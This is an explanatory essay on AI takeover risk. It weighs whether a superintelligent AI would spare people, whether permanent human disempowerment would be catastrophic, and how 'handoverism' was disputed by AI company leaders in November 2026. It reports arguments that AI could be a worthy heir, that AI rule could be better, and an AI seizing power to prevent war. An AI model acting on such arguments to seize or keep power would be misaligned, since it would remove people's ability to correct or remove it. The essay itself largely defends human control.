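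Another objection to the argument that sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources is that a billionth of an enormous total can still be a great deal. Suppose an AI could reach a billion galaxies but would have to give up one of them to spare people. One critic compared this to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and who spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, and still prefer an extra galaxy to sparing people.

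If sparing people means giving up one galaxy, whether the AI does so depends on the kind of concern it has for them. If it values human survival as much as half a galaxy, it will take the galaxy and let people die, however many galaxies it already has. If it is willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people and has a billion galaxies, it will spare them, because it would give up as many as 1,000 galaxies to do so.

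Greenblatt answered that he had the second kind of concern in mind. He thinks it is fairly natural, because even people who care a lot about consequences would probably refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour the people already using that matter. Most people who refused would do so without weighing the gain, because they would see killing everyone as something they must not do. An AI that had learned the same restraint would spare people even if it had to give up a lot, but it would also have had a reason not to seize power over them.

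## Would a world ruled by AI be bad if people lived?

An AI that spared people might still run everything, and some people would not mind. They reject the last of Carlsmith's six premises, that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Lowering his probability for that premise from 95% to 50% would cut his original estimate of the overall risk from about 5% to 2.7%, without making a takeover less likely.

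Disempowerment could also be bad without being an existential catastrophe. If an AI abolished elections but left people with long, happy lives, it would have wronged them, though humanity might still have most of its prospects.

### What people would lose

Bales mostly sets aside how bad disempowerment would be, though he notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. His distinctions still help answer the question. Power over people is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. An honourable basketball coach has this power over players but doesn't disempower them, because they agreed to it and benefit from it. This power becomes domination when it is illegitimate, for instance because the ruler can ignore people's interests.

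The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a ruler can dominate people without using his power over them. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but only because the master chooses not to beat him. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, argues that people should want to avoid AI having such power, even if it is never used. If he is right, a kind AI that nobody could hold to account would still dominate everyone.

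Bales takes no position on that view. Three imagined futures involve domination, incapacitation (of people's capacity to flourish) and disenfranchisement (from decisions about civilisation) to different degrees:

| Future | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live comfortably but decide nothing | Yes, if unused power counts | No | Complete |
| People keep the Earth and AI takes everything else | Little, if people can defend the Earth | No | Complete beyond the Earth |
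| AI governs better than people did | Depends on whether people agreed and can remove it | No, and people might gain abilities | Yes, unless people can overrule it |

### Comfort without control

Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave the human race "like pet Labradors", according to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. A well-kept Labrador has food, company and medical care, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds.

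One defence of this future is that most people already have almost no say in how they are governed. A citizen of a large country can vote for sixty years without changing the result of an election, so losing the vote might make no difference to that person. But citizens acting together can remove a government that harms them, which gives the government a reason to pay attention to each of them. People under dictators would have less to lose. Even so, dictators die and their subjects sometimes overthrow them, whereas an AI would not die of old age.

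If people said they were happy under AI rule, that would be weak evidence that it was good for them. Bales points out that an AI could influence civilisation by shaping what people want and believe. People might also be unable to judge their rulers. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

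It is also unclear what kind of AI would create a world where people live comfortably but without control. An AI with modest goals would have little reason to rule. Bales thinks that one with vast, long-term goals might suppress even minor human interference, which would make people's lives much less comfortable. Such a world is therefore most plausible if the AI has large ambitions and also cares somewhat about people.

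### Keeping the Earth

Bales describes another future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI takes the rest of the Milky Way and builds a civilisation there. The AI might leave the Earth alone because it cared slightly about people, or because people had weapons that could survive a first strike and made the Earth too dangerous to take. People would govern themselves but have no say in most of what civilisation became.

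Whether AI rule would be a catastrophe if people lived depends partly on whether a good future needs a lot of resources. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If the value of a future is proportional to the resources people use well, people who kept only one star would have at most a hundred-billionth of the value they could have had. If one planet has room for nearly everything worthwhile, such as friendship, art and knowledge, they would have lost very little.

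Someone who accepts the proportional view should also count whatever the AI does with the other stars. Suppose each star in the AI's civilisation is worth a fraction *v* of what it would be worth in a human one. As a share of what people could have achieved, the galaxy's total value is then:

10⁻¹¹ + (1 − 10⁻¹¹)*v* ≈ *v*

If the AI fills the galaxy with unconscious machines that calculate digits of pi, *v* is zero and almost all of the future's value is lost. If it creates billions of happy, curious minds, *v* might be close to 1 or higher. On this view, letting people keep the Earth makes almost no difference to how good the future is.

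Whether an AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on the definition. Bostrom's definition, which Bales quotes, concerns the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. A galaxy of flourishing machines would not be a catastrophe under this definition, but it might be under one that considers only humanity's prospects.

Bales adds that people should judge such a future differently before and after the AI exists. In a society shared by people and AI systems, it might be fair for the AI systems to have more influence if they outnumbered people and their interests mattered morally. But that doesn't give people a reason to create them.

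### Could AI be a worthy heir?

Some people think *v* could be high enough to justify humanity stepping aside. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as the children of human minds, who would inherit the future. The comparison suggests that this need not be a tragedy, since parents don't usually see it as one when their children surpass them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that AI will succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Thorstad mentions that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous, which would be a similar reason to reject Carlsmith's last premise.

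We can't tell from an AI's abilities whether it has experiences. If the AIs that inherited the world had none, nobody would enjoy what they built. Conscious AIs might still have worthless aims, or place no value on beauty or on preventing suffering.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI has experiences and, if it does, a 20% chance that its civilisation is as good as a human one. If the civilisation is otherwise worth nothing, the expected value of *v* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Even someone who believes that AI could be a worthy heir to humanity could then expect a takeover to destroy 90% of the future's value.

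A takeover would also be evidence that the AI was not a worthy heir. Children normally inherit from parents who want them to, and an AI that shared humanity's best values would probably care whether people agreed to be replaced. There could be exceptions, such as an AI that seized power reluctantly to prevent a nuclear war. But the possibility of worthy heirs is mainly a reason to create them carefully, and people would have to stay in control long enough to do that. If AI systems have interests that matter, people could give them rights and a share of resources without letting them decide everything.

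### People who would never exist

If an AI let everyone live out a comfortable life but prevented any more births, humanity would die out in little more than a century. Thorstad cites the philosophers Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the view that adding people with good lives does not make the world better. On this view, the people who would have been born lose nothing, because they never exist.

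Even if only the roughly 8 billion people alive now count, an AI would still frustrate some of their deepest wishes. Many want children or grandchildren, and many do work that matters mainly because others will come later, such as medical research or planting a forest that takes a century to grow.

The view has a stranger consequence if births continue. A takeover would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive would owe their existence to it. Suppose the AI keeps these people as servants, with lives just worth living. It hasn't made them worse off, since they would not otherwise exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The same reasoning would excuse a human ruler who founded hereditary slavery, which is a good reason to distrust it. A defender could reply that the AI violates its servants' rights without making them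 worse off, but this concedes that AI rule can wrong future people.

Thorstad also mentions David Benatar's view that a future without people might not be a catastrophe, because our descendants might suffer. The same worry applies to AI successors if they can suffer.

### If AI governed better

Most people who would welcome AI rule expect it to improve life for existing people. Mills describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others as reasoning that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

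The comparison is weaker for government than for driving. A city can count crashes per mile and take the cars off the road if the rate rises. There is only one world on which to test a world government, and people disagree about what a good result would be. If the AI is also too powerful to remove, nobody can end the test when it goes badly.

Suppose human governments go wrong after ten good years on average, and people take five years to replace a bad one. They then have good government about two thirds of the time. Suppose an AI has just a 1% chance of going wrong each year, but nobody can replace it when it does. The chance that it still governs well after 40 years is:

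0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

By then the AI is no more likely than human government to be governing well, and after 300 years the chance is only about 5%. If its yearly risk were 0.01%, that chance would take about 4,000 years to fall to the human level, so a sufficiently reliable AI could be better for a very long time. But people would have to establish that reliability before giving up the power to correct mistakes. They might also make their own moral errors permanent. For example, a ruler that still enforced the common values of 1700 would permit slavery.

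If people could replace the AI within five years of it going wrong, even the version with a 1% yearly risk would govern well about 95% of the time. So anyone who cares only about good government has a strong reason to want an AI that people can remove.

Being able to remove an AI from power would matter less if it never went wrong, but people might still value governing themselves. Many adults would not let a parent choose their job or spouse, even if they believed the parent would choose better, partly because they value making these decisions themselves. People give some authority to judges and central bankers, but elected governments can eventually change the rules those officials work under.

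It is harder to say how much self-government is worth. Someone might reasonably give up much of it to prevent a war that would kill millions. Self-government is valuable enough in itself that permanent AI rule would be a real loss, but perhaps not a loss of most of humanity's prospects. A figure as high as Carlsmith's 95% therefore depends more on the danger of a ruler that nobody can correct, and on the possibility that a misaligned AI's own projects might have little value.

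### A takeover and a handover

People who want AI to govern usually imagine humans giving it power rather than AI seizing it. Whether this would avoid the objections to a takeover depends on who agrees to it and whether they can change their minds. If a country lets AI run its tax system and can end the arrangement, its citizens have delegated work and kept control. If people give AI permanent control over everything, they are disempowered even if they all vote for it, and so are later generations, who had no say in the decision.

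A small group could also hand over power that belongs to others. If the staff of one company gave an AI control of the world against the wishes of governments and voters, that would be an AI takeover with human help. People who keep a right to take control back may be unable to use it if they have delegated so much that they can't manage without AI.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) uses "handoverism" to mean the belief that humanity should give ultimate control of its future to an all-powerful AI. Williams cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handoverism, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public.

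Some people who expect humans to hand control to AI don't want that to happen, and people who accept AI rule because they see no alternative have hardly chosen it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who says that rule by a benevolent AI is "not my preferred outcome", but better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls such expectations a "silent consensus" in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay published by OpenAI and adapted from his lecture at Harvard. He told the Harvard audience that people share this consensus because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

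### The dispute of November 2026

A week later, company leaders were publicly arguing about the issue. On November 25, Mills reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

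Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay, he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

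Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people must "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". According to Castro, Amodei compared AI rule to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

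Amodei's defence relied on distinguishing between governing society and completing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but his view of letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software was "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He thought such automation would save many lives, but that some uses, especially building more powerful AI, might have to slow down or stop.

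Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Altman had used the same words as Amodei that month when he called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", so the two men agreed on the main question.

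Amodei's distinction is clear for a self-driving car, but less clear for his own example of an economy in which AI decides how to distribute resources. Deciding how to distribute an economy's resources is governing, even if each payment is a separate task. A more useful test might be whether people can understand what the AI is doing and take the work back. They could easily do both with self-driving cars, but might not be able to with an AI that allocates everyone's income.

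In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on November 30 to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to companies that didn't.

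The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the post but doubted that good intentions would be enough. He argues in *AI #197* (2026) that strong forces will push people towards a handover once superintelligence exists, and that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he finds every alternative to a handover worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI at all. OpenAI's limits would avoid this dilemma only if they kept AI weak enough for people to overrule it and every company able to build something stronger followed them.
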